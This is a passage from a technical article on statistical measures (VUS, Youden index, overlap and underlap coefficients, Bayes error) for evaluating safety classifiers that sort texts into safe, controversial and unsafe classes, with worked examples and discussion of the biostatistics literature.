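Stochastic ordering is also too weak to guarantee that the two Youden thresholds can be set separately, as they were in the running example, although Nakas states that it does guarantee this. In one counterexample, safe texts fall half at level 1 and half at level 3, controversial texts half at 1 and half at 4, and unsafe texts half at 2 and half at 4. These classes are stochastically ordered, but the threshold that best separates safe from controversial lies above level 3, while the one that best separates controversial from unsafe lies below level 2, which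 is the wrong order. Adding the separate results gives 2.0, but a correctly ordered pair can reach at most 1.5. Software that optimises the pairs separately should check that the safe/controversial threshold is below the controversial/unsafe threshold.

### The swapped example

Exchanging two labels in the running example leaves the three bell curves unchanged but gives safe texts a mean of 0, controversial texts a mean of 4 and unsafe texts a mean of 2. A guard could produce this ordering if it reacted mainly to heated language, and the controversial texts were angry while the unsafe ones were polite. The table compares the measures before and after the exchange, with equal class sizes.

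| Measure | Means 0, 2, 4 | Means 0, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict merged AUC | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Loose merged AUC | 0.960 | 0.500 |
| VUS | 0.843 | 0.077 |
| Three-class Youden index | 2.37 | 1.95 |
| Hand and Till's M | 0.925 | 0.925 |

The classes are as far apart as before, since the underlap coefficient, the area under whichever density is highest at each score, is 2.37 in both columns. But the VUS has dropped to less than half its chance value of 1/6, because a trio now counts as correct only when the unsafe text scores higher than the controversial one.

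The loose AUC falls to 0.5 because two comparisons cancel out. An unsafe text outscores a safe one with probability 0.921 and a controversial one with probability 0.079, which average to 0.5. In a test set with 80% safe, 15% controversial and 5% unsafe texts, safe texts dominate the merged class and the loose AUC is 0.79. A reader would take this for a mediocre classifier and could not tell from the number that two classes are in the wrong order. The strict AUC does not show the error either, because it merges the two classes that changed places.

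The Youden index is the most misleading of the four single-score measures here. Its lower threshold is 2, which classifies 97.7% of safe texts correctly. Any finite upper threshold loses more controversial texts than it gains unsafe ones, so the index is highest when the upper threshold is infinite and the classifier never outputs "unsafe". The classifier then gets 97.7% of controversial texts and none of the unsafe ones right, but the three rates still sum to 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 3.

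### What "relies on" means

*The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* says that VUS and the Youden index "rely on a stochastic ordering assumption", whereas Nakas notes when introducing the ROC curve that he imposes no such ordering. Both can be right, because interpreting a measure can require an assumption that computing it does not.

The probability P(S < C < U) is defined for any three distributions, and the usual estimate of it is as accurate for the swapped example as for the original. A VUS of 0.077 is the correct probability that three random texts, one from each class, come in the stated order.

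The ordering is needed to read a low value as poor separation. Take continuous scores and go back to the formula

VUS = ∫ F_S(x) (1 − F_U(x)) f_C(x) dx.

Under stochastic ordering, F_S is at least F_C and 1 − F_U is at least 1 − F_C. Replacing both can only lower the integral, so

VUS ≥ ∫ F_C(x) (1 − F_C(x)) f_C(x) dx = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The two sides are equal only if all three distributions are the same. So when the ordering holds, VUS cannot fall below its chance value of 1/6, and it equals 1/6 only if the scores don't separate the classes at all. Without the ordering, a VUS near 1/6 may come from a useless classifier or from a good one with its classes in an unexpected order.

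By the same bound, a VUS clearly below 1/6 proves that the assumed order is wrong, but the order can also be wrong when the VUS is above 1/6. For example, with means of 0 for safe, 2.2 for controversial and 2 for unsafe texts, the VUS is about 0.39 even though the upper two classes are reversed.

### Equal averages, different spread

Exchanging two labels is easy to undo, but differences in spread are harder to correct. Suppose unsafe and controversial texts both have a mean score of 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. This is a mild version of what Tasawong and colleagues saw, where guards scored many sensitive texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

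The AUC between the unsafe and controversial classes is 0.50, by symmetry, but their densities share only 0.68 of their area. The densities cross at 0.64 and 3.36, and the unsafe density is higher between those points and lower outside them. When the classes are equally common, a rule that uses both crossings gets 66% of texts right, while the best single threshold gets 58%. Reversing the score leaves the AUC at 0.50.

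In this example, neither the controversial nor the unsafe class is stochastically larger than the other. A threshold two units above the common mean flags 16% of the controversial texts and 2% of the unsafe ones. One two units below the mean flags 84% of the controversial texts and 98% of the unsafe ones. The ROC curve lies on one side of the diagonal for high thresholds and on the other for low thresholds, and the areas between the curve and the diagonal cancel.

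Normal distributions with unequal spreads are never stochastically ordered, because their cumulative curves always cross at some point. The violation can be tiny, though. Robbiano (2013), in *Statistical learning methods for ranking*, uses an example with means of −0.5, 1 and 2.5 and variances of 1, 1 and 2. The cumulative curves of the upper two classes cross at about −2.6, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 texts of either class score below that. Such a small violation is no reason to discard a VUS. The important questions are how far the curves are out of order and over how much of the data.

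### When one best score exists

So far the question has been whether a given score puts the classes in order, but a developer might ask whether some better score could. With two classes, a best score always exists. Suppose a moderator can tolerate false alarms on 5% of safe texts and wants to catch as many unsafe ones as possible. Flagging texts with features x uses up that allowance in proportion to f_S(x) and catches unsafe texts in proportion to f_U(x), so the moderator should first flag the texts with the largest f_U(x) / f_S(x). The same argument holds for any allowance, so ranking by this ratio gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point, a standard result that goes back to Neyman and Pearson.

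With three classes, each pair has its own ratio, and different ratios can put the same texts in different orders. In the earlier example, text A has probabilities of 0.5 for safe, 0.1 for controversial and 0.4 for unsafe, and text B has 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. We assume that these probabilities are correct and that the classes are equally common.

| Ratio | Text A | Text B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
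| Controversial to safe | 0.2 | 7 | B |
| Unsafe to controversial | 4 | 0.29 | A |

No single score can be best for both comparisons, because separating controversial from safe texts requires ranking B above A, while separating unsafe from controversial texts requires the reverse. Different class frequencies would multiply each row by a constant and leave the last column unchanged.

Clémençon, Robbiano and Vayatis (2013), in *Ranking Data with Ordinal Labels*, show that this kind of conflict is the only obstacle to an optimal scoring function. A scoring function is optimal if, for every pair of classes, a text with a higher likelihood ratio always gets a higher score. Such a function exists if and only if the ratios for neighbouring classes never rank two texts in opposite orders. This is a monotone likelihood-ratio condition on the texts themselves, and it is the same as likelihood-ratio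 ordering when the score is the only thing known about a text.

If the condition holds, an optimal score has an ROC surface at least as high as any other score's at every point, and so the largest possible VUS. One such score is the expected class, p(controversial) + 2 × p(unsafe), computed from the true probabilities. If the condition fails, no score has the highest surface everywhere, and raising the surface at some points means lowering it at others.

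Robbiano's thesis, which contains the proofs, also shows that under the condition, a score's VUS falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of its shortfalls in the two neighbouring AUCs. For example, a score that is 0.01 below the best AUC for safe against controversial, and 0.01 below for controversial against unsafe, is at most 0.02 below the best VUS. A developer who brings both neighbouring AUCs close to their best values can therefore be confident that the VUS will be close to its best too.

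Without the condition, one can still search for the score with the largest VUS, but Robbiano calls interpreting the result as an optimal ordering "highly questionable". He constructs a case with three objects in which two rankings tie for the largest VUS but place two of the objects in opposite orders.

The condition can be plausible for safety labels if they come from one underlying scale. Robbiano shows that it holds when the classes are made by adding uniform random noise to some function g(x) and cutting the result at fixed thresholds, as long as the thresholds lie within the range of the noisy values. In that case, g is an optimal score. Qwen3Guard's controversial class nearly fits this description because it is made by a strict and a loose version of roughly the same model. Labels from human annotators are less likely to fit. Annotators may label both a text about a local taboo and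 a text with partial instructions for a weapon as controversial, but for unrelated reasons, so the evidence for "not safe" and the evidence for "unsafe" need not rise together.

More classes make the condition harder to meet, since every neighbouring pair adds a ratio that must agree with the others. Clémençon and Achab (2018), in *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions*, extend the condition to a continuous label, such as a severity rating on a sliding scale. It then has to hold for every possible cut of the scale, and they call checking it "a very challenging statistical task".

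When a guard returns a score vector, its scores allow a rough check of the condition. If the condition holds and the probabilities are right, rankings by p(unsafe) and by 1 − p(safe) never put two texts in opposite orders. Texts A and B fail this check. A few reversals between texts with nearly equal scores may be estimation error, but frequent, large reversals suggest that no single score will serve both a strict and a loose policy well.

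### Tree and umbrella orderings

Some users don't need the full order. In a tree ordering, one class scores lowest and the other two score higher, in no fixed order. A children's app that blocks everything except safe texts needs only a tree ordering with safe at the bottom. In an umbrella ordering, one class scores highest and the other two score lower, in no fixed order. A service that blocks only unsafe texts needs only an umbrella ordering with unsafe at the top.

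Nakas and Alonzo (2007), in *ROC Graphs for Assessing the Ability of a Diagnostic Marker*, developed the umbrella volume for both of these situations, despite its name. For a tree ordering with safe at the bottom, it is the sum of two ordinary volumes:

P(safe lowest) = P(S < C < U) + P(S < U < C).

In the swapped example, the volume for safe at the bottom is 0.077 + 0.843 = 0.920, the same as before the exchange. The corresponding volume for unsafe at the top is 0.078, far below its chance value of 1/3. Reporting both volumes shows that the order has failed for unsafe texts but not for safe ones.

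The merged AUCs measure similar things, and statisticians who work on tree orderings call them "naive" AUCs. *Receiver operating characteristic analysis under tree orderings* proposes a new curve, with its own area, that avoids the merged AUCs' dependence on class sizes and the umbrella volume's restriction to three classes. That restriction would matter for a set of five severity tiers. *A New Evaluation Strategy for Diagnostic Tests Under Umbrella or Tree Ordering* (To, Adimari and Chiogna, 2025) has since proposed further curves and summary indexes for tree and umbrella orderings.

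Like the merged AUCs, all these measures leave out how well the classifier separates the two unordered classes. A tree ordering therefore makes sense when the user will treat those classes alike, but it is a poor choice if the only reason for it is a low VUS.

For the umbrella volume, Nakas counts a trio with three equal scores as 1/6, the same as for VUS. A guard that gives every text the same score therefore gets a volume of 1/6 instead of the chance value of 1/3. When a guard outputs only a few risk levels, it is better to count these ties as 1/3, because breaking them at random would make the safe text lowest a third of the time.

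### Reversing or transforming the score

Sometimes the classes are out of order only because the scores run backwards. If a guard returns the probability that a text is safe, safe texts get the highest scores, and multiplying the scores by −1 restores the intended order. Reversal always works with two classes; for example, it turns an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9. It can fail with three classes, because there are six possible orders and reversal swaps only the lowest and highest classes. In the swapped example, it lowers the VUS from 0.077 to about 0.001.

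The better fix there is to change the assumed order to safe, unsafe, controversial, which brings the VUS back to 0.843. The thresholds then work too, with scores up to 1 meaning safe, scores from 1 to 3 unsafe, and higher scores controversial. But the analyst has to find the order first, and should use separate data to do so. Trying all six orders and reporting the largest VUS inflates the result, since the largest of six estimates from a useless score will usually be above 1/6. *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* also notes that setting the order by hand is easy for a few markers but impractical for dozens. A comparison of many guards across many kinds of harm soon reaches that size.

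A transformation that is neither always increasing nor always decreasing can raise the AUC. In the example with equal means, replacing each score by its distance from 2 tends to give the widely spread controversial texts larger values, and the AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.70. In the table of risk levels, swapping levels 2 and 3 raises the AUC between unsafe and controversial texts from 0.70 to 0.75. Both transformations rank texts by the likelihood ratio, so no other function of the same scores can give a higher AUC for that pair of classes.

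For three classes, a transformation may achieve only part of this. Suppose an analyst keeps the order safe, controversial, unsafe in the swapped example, and assigns a new score of 0 to texts with original scores up to 1, 2 to those from 1 to 3, and 1 to those above 3. The VUS rises from 0.077 to 0.59, still well short of 0.843. As the original score increases, the ratio of controversial to safe rises and the ratio of unsafe to controversial falls, so every pair of texts with different scores produces the conflict described above. No transformation of this score can be optimal for the intended order, even though the score is optimal for the order safe, unsafe, controversial.

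Another difficulty is that real distributions are unknown. The underlap paper describes a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues that transforms a marker's values to raise its VUS, and reports that the method depends crucially on the values being normally distributed. Scores from safety classifiers often cluster near 0 and 1 and rarely look normal. A transformation fitted on the test data will also overstate the classifier's performance. The improved VUS describes the deployed classifier only if that version applies the same transformation.

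### Checking the order

The quickest way to check the order is to compute the pairwise AUCs. Nakas suggests using the AUCs of adjacent classes as a rule of thumb for finding the correct order. In the swapped example, the AUC of unsafe over controversial is 0.079, far below 0.5, which shows that the two classes are in the wrong order. This check misses differences in spread, because the cumulative curves can cross even when the AUC is 0.5 or well above it.

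A plot of the three cumulative curves shows both problems. Under stochastic ordering, the safe curve is on top, the controversial curve in the middle and the unsafe curve at the bottom, and they may touch but not cross. In the swapped example, the unsafe curve is above the controversial one along its whole length. In the example with unequal spread, the two curves cross at the common mean. The ROC curve of each neighbouring pair shows whether likelihood-ratio ordering holds. Its slope at each threshold is the likelihood ratio there, so the slope should never rise from left to right. The four risk levels give slopes of 4, 0.67, 1.5 and 0.25 from left to right, and the rise from 0.67 to 1.5 violates the ordering.

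Estimated curves fluctuate, and small crossings are common. *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* plotted such curves for three markers of Alzheimer's disease, using a study of 1,007 people who were cognitively normal, mildly impaired or had dementia. All three markers violated the expected order somewhere, mostly at the youngest and oldest ages, where there were few patients. The violations had little practical effect, since the Youden index and the underlap coefficient largely agreed at most ages. But assuming an entirely wrong order gave badly misleading Youden values.

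Formal tests need some care because most do not test the order. Nakas describes a test of whether VUS equals 1/6, and the Mann–Whitney test checks whether AUC equals 0.5. A significant result rejects identical distributions in favour of a tendency in the expected direction, but it does not establish that the classes are stochastically ordered, as the example with a VUS of 0.39 shows. Nakas also cites a 2009 comparison by Alonzo and colleagues of tests for restricted orderings in three classes.

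To test the order itself, it has to be the hypothesis that the data could reject. The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for two classes. Its statistic is the largest amount by which the curve that should be lower rises above the other one:

D = max over t of [F_U(t) − F_C(t)].

With m texts in one class and n in the other, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.22 × √((m + n) / (mn)). For 200 texts per class, the limit is 0.12. The test would detect the swap in the swapped example almost every time, since the true D there is 0.68. It would miss the problem in the example with unequal spread fairly often, because the true D of 0.16 is close to the limit. Passing is therefore weak evidence when classes are small, and reporting D with a confidence interval is more informative than reporting only pass or fail. The plot and the test should also be repeated within each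 harm category that has enough texts, because an order that holds for the whole test set can fail within some categories.

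## Overlap and underlap coefficients

Unlike VUS and the Youden index, overlap measures need no expected order, because they only compare how common each score is in each class.

### Overlap between two classes

Plot the densities f and g of two classes on the same axes. The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves:

OVL(f, g) = ∫ min{f(x), g(x)} dx.

The overlap coefficient (OVL) is 1 when two classes have identical score distributions and 0 when they never share a score. For a service that returns only a few risk levels, a sum over the levels replaces the integral. In the earlier table, the controversial and unsafe classes share 10%, 20%, 20% and 10% at the four levels, so their OVL is 0.60.

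Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, give a formula for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ:

OVL = 2Φ(−|difference between the means| / 2σ).

Neighbouring classes in the running example are 2 apart, which gives an OVL of 0.317. Safe and unsafe texts are 4 apart, which gives 0.046. The safe and controversial curves cross at a score of 1, and their overlap consists of the 15.9% of safe texts above that point and the 15.9% of controversial texts below it. A threshold at 1 misclassifies exactly these texts. In general, OVL is the sum of the two classes' error rates under a rule that assigns each score to the class with the higher density there.

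The formula can be far off when the curves are not bell-shaped. Pastore and Calcagnì compared the exam scores of 22 male and 59 female students, whose average scores were close. The formula gave an overlap of 0.91, but densities estimated from the scores gave 0.66. With so few students, 0.66 is a rough estimate, but a gap that large suggests the distributions differ in shape even though their averages are close.

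OVL is also a familiar distance in disguise. For any two numbers, min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2, and each density has a total area of 1, so

OVL(f, g) = 1 − ½ ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx.

The term after the minus sign is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two classes that fall in any one set of scores. The set can have gaps. Among the four risk levels, the set with the largest difference is levels 2 and 4, which contain 70% of unsafe texts and 30% of controversial ones. The difference is 0.40, or 1 − 0.60. The best single threshold gives a difference of only 0.30.

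This freedom is why OVL can detect a difference in spread that AUC misses. In the earlier example with equal means and unequal spreads, the AUC was 0.50 and the OVL was 0.68.

The two measures do constrain each other. Suppose the OVL is v. Each class then consists of a common part, with share v, and a part of its own. When both texts of a pair come from the common part, which happens with probability v², each is equally likely to score higher. At best, the classifier ranks all the other pairs correctly, and at worst it ranks them all wrongly, so

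v²/2 ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − v²/2.

A small overlap allows either a very high or a very low AUC. With an OVL of 0.317, the AUC must lie between 0.05 and 0.95, and in the running example it is 0.921.

### Changing the scale of the scores

OVL does not depend on the units of the score. Let ψ be a strictly increasing, differentiable transformation, such as the one from probabilities to log-odds. A score x becomes u = ψ(x), and the density of the transformed scores at u is f(x) / ψ′(x), because the transformation stretches the scale around x by a factor of ψ′(x). The same factor divides g(x), so the smaller density stays the smaller one. Since du = ψ′(x) dx, the factor cancels:

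∫ min{f(x) / ψ′(x), g(x) / ψ′(x)} du = ∫ min{f(x), g(x)} dx.

The proof works for the minimum or maximum of any number of densities, and for a decreasing transformation with |ψ′(x)| as the factor. *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (Zhang, Inácio and Wade, 2026) extends the result for the maximum to smooth invertible maps of several variables.

Rounding isn't invertible, and it can make classes look more alike. If a service reports only whether a score in the running example is above 2, the OVL between safe and controversial texts rises from 0.317 to 0.523. If it reports whether the score is above 1, the OVL stays at 0.317, because the curves cross there and the output still shows which density is higher. A commercial service's cut-offs for its risk levels can therefore reduce the separation between classes, but can't increase it beyond that of the underlying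 score.

### Two extensions to three classes

Two papers from 2025 disagree about how to include a third class. Sierra Marquina, Pardo and Franco-Pereira (2025), in *Advanced Biomarker Analysis for Early Alzheimer's Detection*, keep the minimum:

OVL(f₁, f₂, f₃) = ∫ min{f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x)} dx.

They propose it as an alternative to VUS for judging how well a medical marker separates healthy people, people at an early stage of a disease and people at a late stage. Zhang, Inácio and de Carvalho reject this extension in *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* and use the maximum instead:

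UNL(f₁, f₂, f₃) = ∫ max{f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x)} dx.

This underlap coefficient is the area under the upper outline of the three curves. It ranges from 1, when the classes have identical score distributions, to 3, when they share no scores.

The argument rests on two scenarios with normal distributions. In scenario A, the first two classes nearly coincide and the third lies far to the right. In scenario B, the second class has moved away from the first.

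| Measure | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-class OVL | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| UNL | 2.03 | 2.38 |
| VUS | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Scenario B is close to the running example and is the better result for anyone who needs to separate all three classes. UNL and VUS both rise from A to B, but the three-class OVL stays the same.

The reason is simple when the classes are normal with equal spread. The density of such a class at a score x depends only on the distance from x to the class mean, and it falls as that distance grows. The lowest of the three curves at x therefore belongs to the class whose mean is farthest away. That is always one of the two outer classes, because no point is farther from the middle mean than from both of the others. The middle curve never forms the lower outline, so

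OVL(f₁, f₂, f₃) = OVL(f₁, f₃).

The middle class can lie anywhere between the outer two without affecting the result. The same is true for shifted copies of any single-peaked curve.

Sierra Marquina and colleagues have this problem in their simulation settings, although they don't remark on it. In one setting, the classes are normal with means of 0, ½ and 1 and standard deviation 1. In another, the scores are log-normal, and their logarithms have means of 0, 0 and 1. Taking logarithms changes neither OVL nor VUS, so the settings effectively differ only in the middle class, which is halfway between the outer classes in the first setting and identical to the first class in the second. The three-class OVL is 0.6171 in both settings, while the VUS is 0.3372 in the first and 0.3169 in the second.

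UNL also barely differs between these settings (1.395 and 1.383), because moving the middle class can add little separation when the outer classes are only one standard deviation apart. The choice between the two coefficients matters most for classifiers that separate the outer classes well, as a useful safety classifier should.

The three-class OVL can be 0 even when every pair of classes overlaps. Suppose safe texts fall half at risk level 1 and half at level 2, controversial texts half at 2 and half at 3, and unsafe texts half at 1 and half at 3. No level contains all three classes, so the three-class OVL is 0, the same as for perfect separation. But each pair has an OVL of 0.5, and no rule can achieve an average accuracy above 50% across the classes. The UNL is 1.5, only a quarter of the way from its minimum of 1 to its maximum of 3.

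This makes it risky to judge three-class results by the verbal scale that Sierra Marquina and colleagues quote. That scale comes from earlier work on two classes and counts an OVL below 0.35 as "excellent differentiation". With three classes, a classifier could get that label even if it cannot tell safe texts from controversial ones.

### What the three-class overlap can do

The three-class OVL equals 1 only if all three distributions are the same, so it is a reasonable basis for testing whether a score carries any information about the classes. Sierra Marquina and colleagues use it this way in their simulations. Martínez-Camblor and others had already built such a test in 2008, using the common area of several densities.

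The test is most useful when the classes differ in spread. In one simulation setting, all three classes are normal with mean 0 and have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2. The VUS is 0.1668, almost exactly its chance value, while the three-class OVL is 0.6773. A test based on OVL detected the difference between the classes far more often than one based on VUS. The UNL of 1.33 also reflects this difference.

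So the two papers partly address different questions. A three-class OVL below 1 shows that at least one class differs from the others, but it doesn't show how many classes the score can separate. The underlap paper is right about the second question, which is what "discriminating among three groups" normally means.

The same caution applies to the real data in Sierra Marquina and colleagues, who conclude that a logical-memory score separates three stages of dementia better than a frontal-lobe score, with an OVL of 0.042 against 0.148. Zhang's scenario A also had an OVL of 0.04, even though two of its classes overlapped almost completely. The conclusion is more convincing because the memory score also has the higher VUS, 0.72 against 0.66.

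### How the coefficients are related

The minimum and maximum of three numbers satisfy an identity:

max(a, b, c) = a + b + c − min(a, b) − min(a, c) − min(b, c) + min(a, b, c).

To check it, suppose a ≤ b ≤ c. The three pairwise minimums are a, a and b, and the overall minimum is a. The right-hand side becomes a + b + c − 2a − b + a, which is c. Applying this at every score and adding up the areas gives the relation that the underlap paper derives by a longer route:

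UNL = 3 − OVL(f₁, f₂) − OVL(f₁, f₃) − OVL(f₂, f₃) + OVL(f₁, f₂, f₃).

The three densities have a total area of 3. Subtracting the pairwise overlaps removes the double counting, but it removes the region under all three curves once too often. The last term, the three-class OVL, adds that region back, so if the pairwise overlaps stay the same, a larger three-class overlap means a larger UNL. For two classes, the identity reduces to UNL = 2 − OVL, so UNL gives no information beyond OVL.

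For ordered normal classes with equal spread, the three-class OVL cancels the overlap of the outer pair. That leaves

UNL = 3 − OVL(f₁, f₂) − OVL(f₂, f₃).

In the running example this is 3 − 0.317 − 0.317, or 2.37. The table compares the running example with three variants. All columns except the last are overlap measures.

| Means (safe, controversial, unsafe) | Safe–contr. OVL | Contr.–unsafe OVL | Safe–unsafe OVL | Three-class OVL | UNL | VUS |
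|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 2.37 | 0.843 |
| 0, 4, 2 | 0.046 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.046 | 2.37 | 0.077 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 1.95 | 0.498 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 2.37 | 0.0003 |

In the third row, which matters most for the dispute, the controversial class moves onto the safe class and the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. UNL falls from 2.37 to 1.95, but the three-class OVL doesn't change. The second and fourth rows show that UNL doesn't depend on the order of the classes.

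### When UNL equals the Youden index

Zhang and colleagues prove that UNL is the highest total possible from cutting the range of scores into pieces, assigning each piece to the class with the largest share of its own texts in that piece, and adding up those shares. In the running example, the best cuts are at the two Youden thresholds, 1 and 3.

The three-class Youden index is a restricted version of the same sum. It uses only three pieces and assigns them to safe, controversial and unsafe texts in that order. The index therefore cannot exceed UNL, and the two are equal when the class with the highest density changes only twice, from safe to controversial and then to unsafe.

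Only crossings on the upper outline affect either measure. In the running example, the safe and unsafe curves also cross at a score of 2, but the controversial curve is higher there. The underlap paper calls this an inner crossing.

UNL exceeds the Youden index when the class with the highest density changes more than twice, even if the classes are stochastically ordered. The four risk levels with an added safe class below them gave a Youden index of 2.3 and a UNL of 2.4. A difference in spread often has the same effect. For the three normal classes with equal means and standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2, the Youden index is 1.17 and UNL is 1.33, because two ordered thresholds can use only one tail. The underlap paper has an example with a smaller gap, in which the densities cross four times on their upper outline, the Youden index is 2.20 and UNL is 2.25.

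UNL also exceeds the index when there are only two changes but in the wrong order, as in the swapped example (2.37 against 1.95).

The paper also states that violations of stochastic ordering lead to a UNL above the Youden index, but this is not always true. Suppose 90% of safe texts get low scores and the other 10%, perhaps news reports about violence, are scored just like unsafe texts. All controversial texts get middling scores and all unsafe texts get high ones. A threshold between the middling and high scores then flags 10% of safe texts and no controversial ones, which violates stochastic ordering. Yet as the score rises, the class with the highest density still changes from safe to controversial to unsafe, so both measures equal 2.9.

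The gap between UNL and the Youden index measures how much separation two ordered thresholds leave unused. Using that separation may require an odd rule, such as sending scores of 0.3 and 0.7 for review but not 0.5. Some companies would reasonably refuse to deploy such a rule. The underlap paper recommends UNL for finding promising markers, not for choosing thresholds.

### Reading UNL as a number of groups

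Zhang, Inácio and de Carvalho interpret UNL as the "effective" number of distinct groups. If two classes have the same score distribution and the third shares no scores with them, UNL is 2. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three normal classes of standard deviation 1, two of which have means of −0.1 and 0. As the mean of the third moves from 0 to 6, UNL rises from about 1.04 to 2.04, an increase of one effective group.

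But UNL can also be 2 when no two classes coincide. For example, normal classes with means of 0, 1.35 and 2.70 have a UNL of 2.00. The OVL is 0.50 for each neighbouring pair and 0.18 for the outer pair, so the classifier separates every pair to some extent. When two classes do coincide, UNL does not show which two. This matters for a children's app that allows only safe texts, because the classifier is suitable only if the coinciding classes are controversial and unsafe.

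The pairwise OVLs resolve this and belong in the same table as UNL. If only UNL is available, it still limits them. The identity implies that

2 − (smallest pairwise OVL) ≤ UNL ≤ 3 − (largest pairwise OVL).

If the UNL is 2.37, therefore, no pair can have an OVL above 0.63. If the UNL is 1.2, every pair must have an OVL of at least 0.8, so the classifier doesn't separate any pair well.

The underlap paper found no general formula for converting between VUS and UNL, but the two measures follow a similar trend for ordered normal classes with equal spread. In that setting, the paper suggests that someone who considers a VUS below 0.25 unacceptable might reject a UNL below 1.21. Such conversions are only rough guides. The example with means of 0, 0 and 4 has a UNL of 1.95 and a VUS of 0.50, but three equally spaced classes with the same UNL have a VUS of 0.64.

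### More classes and whole score vectors

UNL extends to K classes and ranges from 1 to K. For ordered normal classes with equal spread, it equals K minus the sum of the neighbouring OVLs. Five severity tiers spaced 2 standard deviations apart would have a UNL of 5 − 4 × 0.317, or 3.73. When the classifier outputs a single score, UNL requires only a one-dimensional integral for any K, whereas VUS requires a (K − 1)-dimensional one.

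Zhang and colleagues note that, for continuous variables, the measure coincides with a distance among several densities that Pham-Gia and others proposed in 2008, before the measure had its current name. *Separation and probability of correct classification among two or more distributions* had already addressed the same subject in 1973.

UNL also applies to whole score vectors, which is useful for a guard with three output probabilities. The integral then runs over all possible vectors instead of single scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that dropping variables, or projecting them linearly onto fewer dimensions, cannot increase UNL. Reducing a score vector to p(unsafe), or to p(controversial) + 2 × p(unsafe), therefore either leaves UNL unchanged or lowers it.

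Using only p(unsafe) as the score can remove all separation between two classes. Suppose a guard gives every safe text the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for safe, controversial and unsafe, every controversial text (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and every unsafe text (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The full vectors separate all three classes, so their UNL is 3. But safe and controversial texts have the same p(unsafe), so the UNL of that score is 2.

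Comparing the two values shows whether the problem lies in the classifier or in the choice of score. If both are low, another formula for combining the probabilities won't help. If only the single score has a low UNL, another formula might help, although no single formula is sure to recover all the separation in a useful order. The comparison needs enough test texts to estimate densities in more than one dimension.

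### The missing direction

UNL does not measure whether a classifier puts the classes in the correct order. Exchanging the class labels never changes UNL, so all six possible orders of the three classes give the same value. The first and last rows of the table both have a UNL of 2.37, but the classifier in the last row gives its highest scores to safe texts. A moderator who sorted a queue by that score would see the most harmful texts last.

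The underlap paper treats this as an advantage, and it is one when researchers are screening many markers. A blood marker that falls as a disease progresses is as informative as one that rises, and they don't want to miss it. They can reverse its sign afterwards. Sierra Marquina and colleagues had to reverse the signs before computing VUS, because healthier people scored higher on all 14 of their markers.

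A safety classifier is usually part of a system that already assumes higher scores mean less safe texts. The system blocks texts that score above a threshold, so it will block the wrong ones if safer texts get higher scores. In that case, a high UNL means only that someone could repair the system by changing how it uses the scores.

The pairwise AUCs add the direction of separation, which the coefficients lack. All three AUCs are above 0.5 in the running example and below 0.5 in the reversed one. In the swapped example, only the AUC for controversial against unsafe texts is below 0.5.

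Interpreting an AUC near 0.5 also requires the OVL of the same pair. When the controversial and safe classes have the same score distribution, their AUC is 0.5 and their OVL is 1, so the score cannot separate them. If the OVL is well below 1, as in the example with unequal spreads, a different rule, such as one with two cut-offs, can still tell some of the texts apart.

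## Bayes error, class frequencies and costs

UNL gives the three classes equal weight, however common each one is. A company that runs a classifier on live traffic, where most texts are safe, also needs to know what share of all texts the classifier will get wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve, given the classifier's output and the class frequencies.

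### From UNL to an error rate

Let π_S, π_C and π_U be the shares of texts that are safe, controversial and unsafe. A rule that answers "controversial" at score x is right about the controversial texts there, which contribute π_C f_C(x) to the total density, and wrong about the rest. At each score, the best answer is therefore the class with the largest frequency-weighted density, and

Bayes error = 1 − ∫ max{π_S f_S(x), π_C f_C(x), π_U f_U(x)} dx.

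Melbourne (2020), in *Strongly Convex Divergences*, proves that no rule does better than choosing the class with the largest term at each score, because any other rule uses a smaller term at some scores.

With equal frequencies, each π is 1/3 and comes out of the integral. What remains is the area under the upper outline of the three densities, which is UNL, so

Bayes error = 1 − UNL/3.

In the running example, the Bayes error is 1 − 2.37/3, or 0.21. A UNL of 1 gives an error of 2/3, the same as guessing. For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is half their OVL, or 0.159 for neighbouring classes in the example.

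Like UNL, the Bayes error stays the same if the scores are reversed, because it is the error rate when the best decision rule is used.

### When most texts are safe

Now suppose that 90% of texts are safe, 7% controversial and 3% unsafe, and the three score distributions stay the same. The best lower threshold is where 0.90 f_S(x) equals 0.07 f_C(x). Since f_C(x) / f_S(x) = exp(2x − 2), this is

x = 1 + ½ ln(0.90 / 0.07) = 2.28.

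The same calculation gives 3 + ½ ln(0.07 / 0.03) = 3.42 for the upper threshold. With equal frequencies, the thresholds were 1 and 3.

The error rate is now 6.7%, down from 21%, but always answering "safe" would give an error rate of only 10%. The best rule correctly labels only 31% of controversial texts, labelling 61% safe and 8% unsafe. It correctly labels 72% of unsafe texts. The pairwise AUCs, the VUS and the UNL are unchanged.

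An error rate on unbalanced traffic therefore needs to be reported with the "always safe" error rate. Here, the thresholds that maximize the Youden index give an error rate of 17.0%, which is worse than "always safe". They mislabel 16% of safe texts, and because safe texts make up 90% of traffic, those mistakes account for most of the errors.

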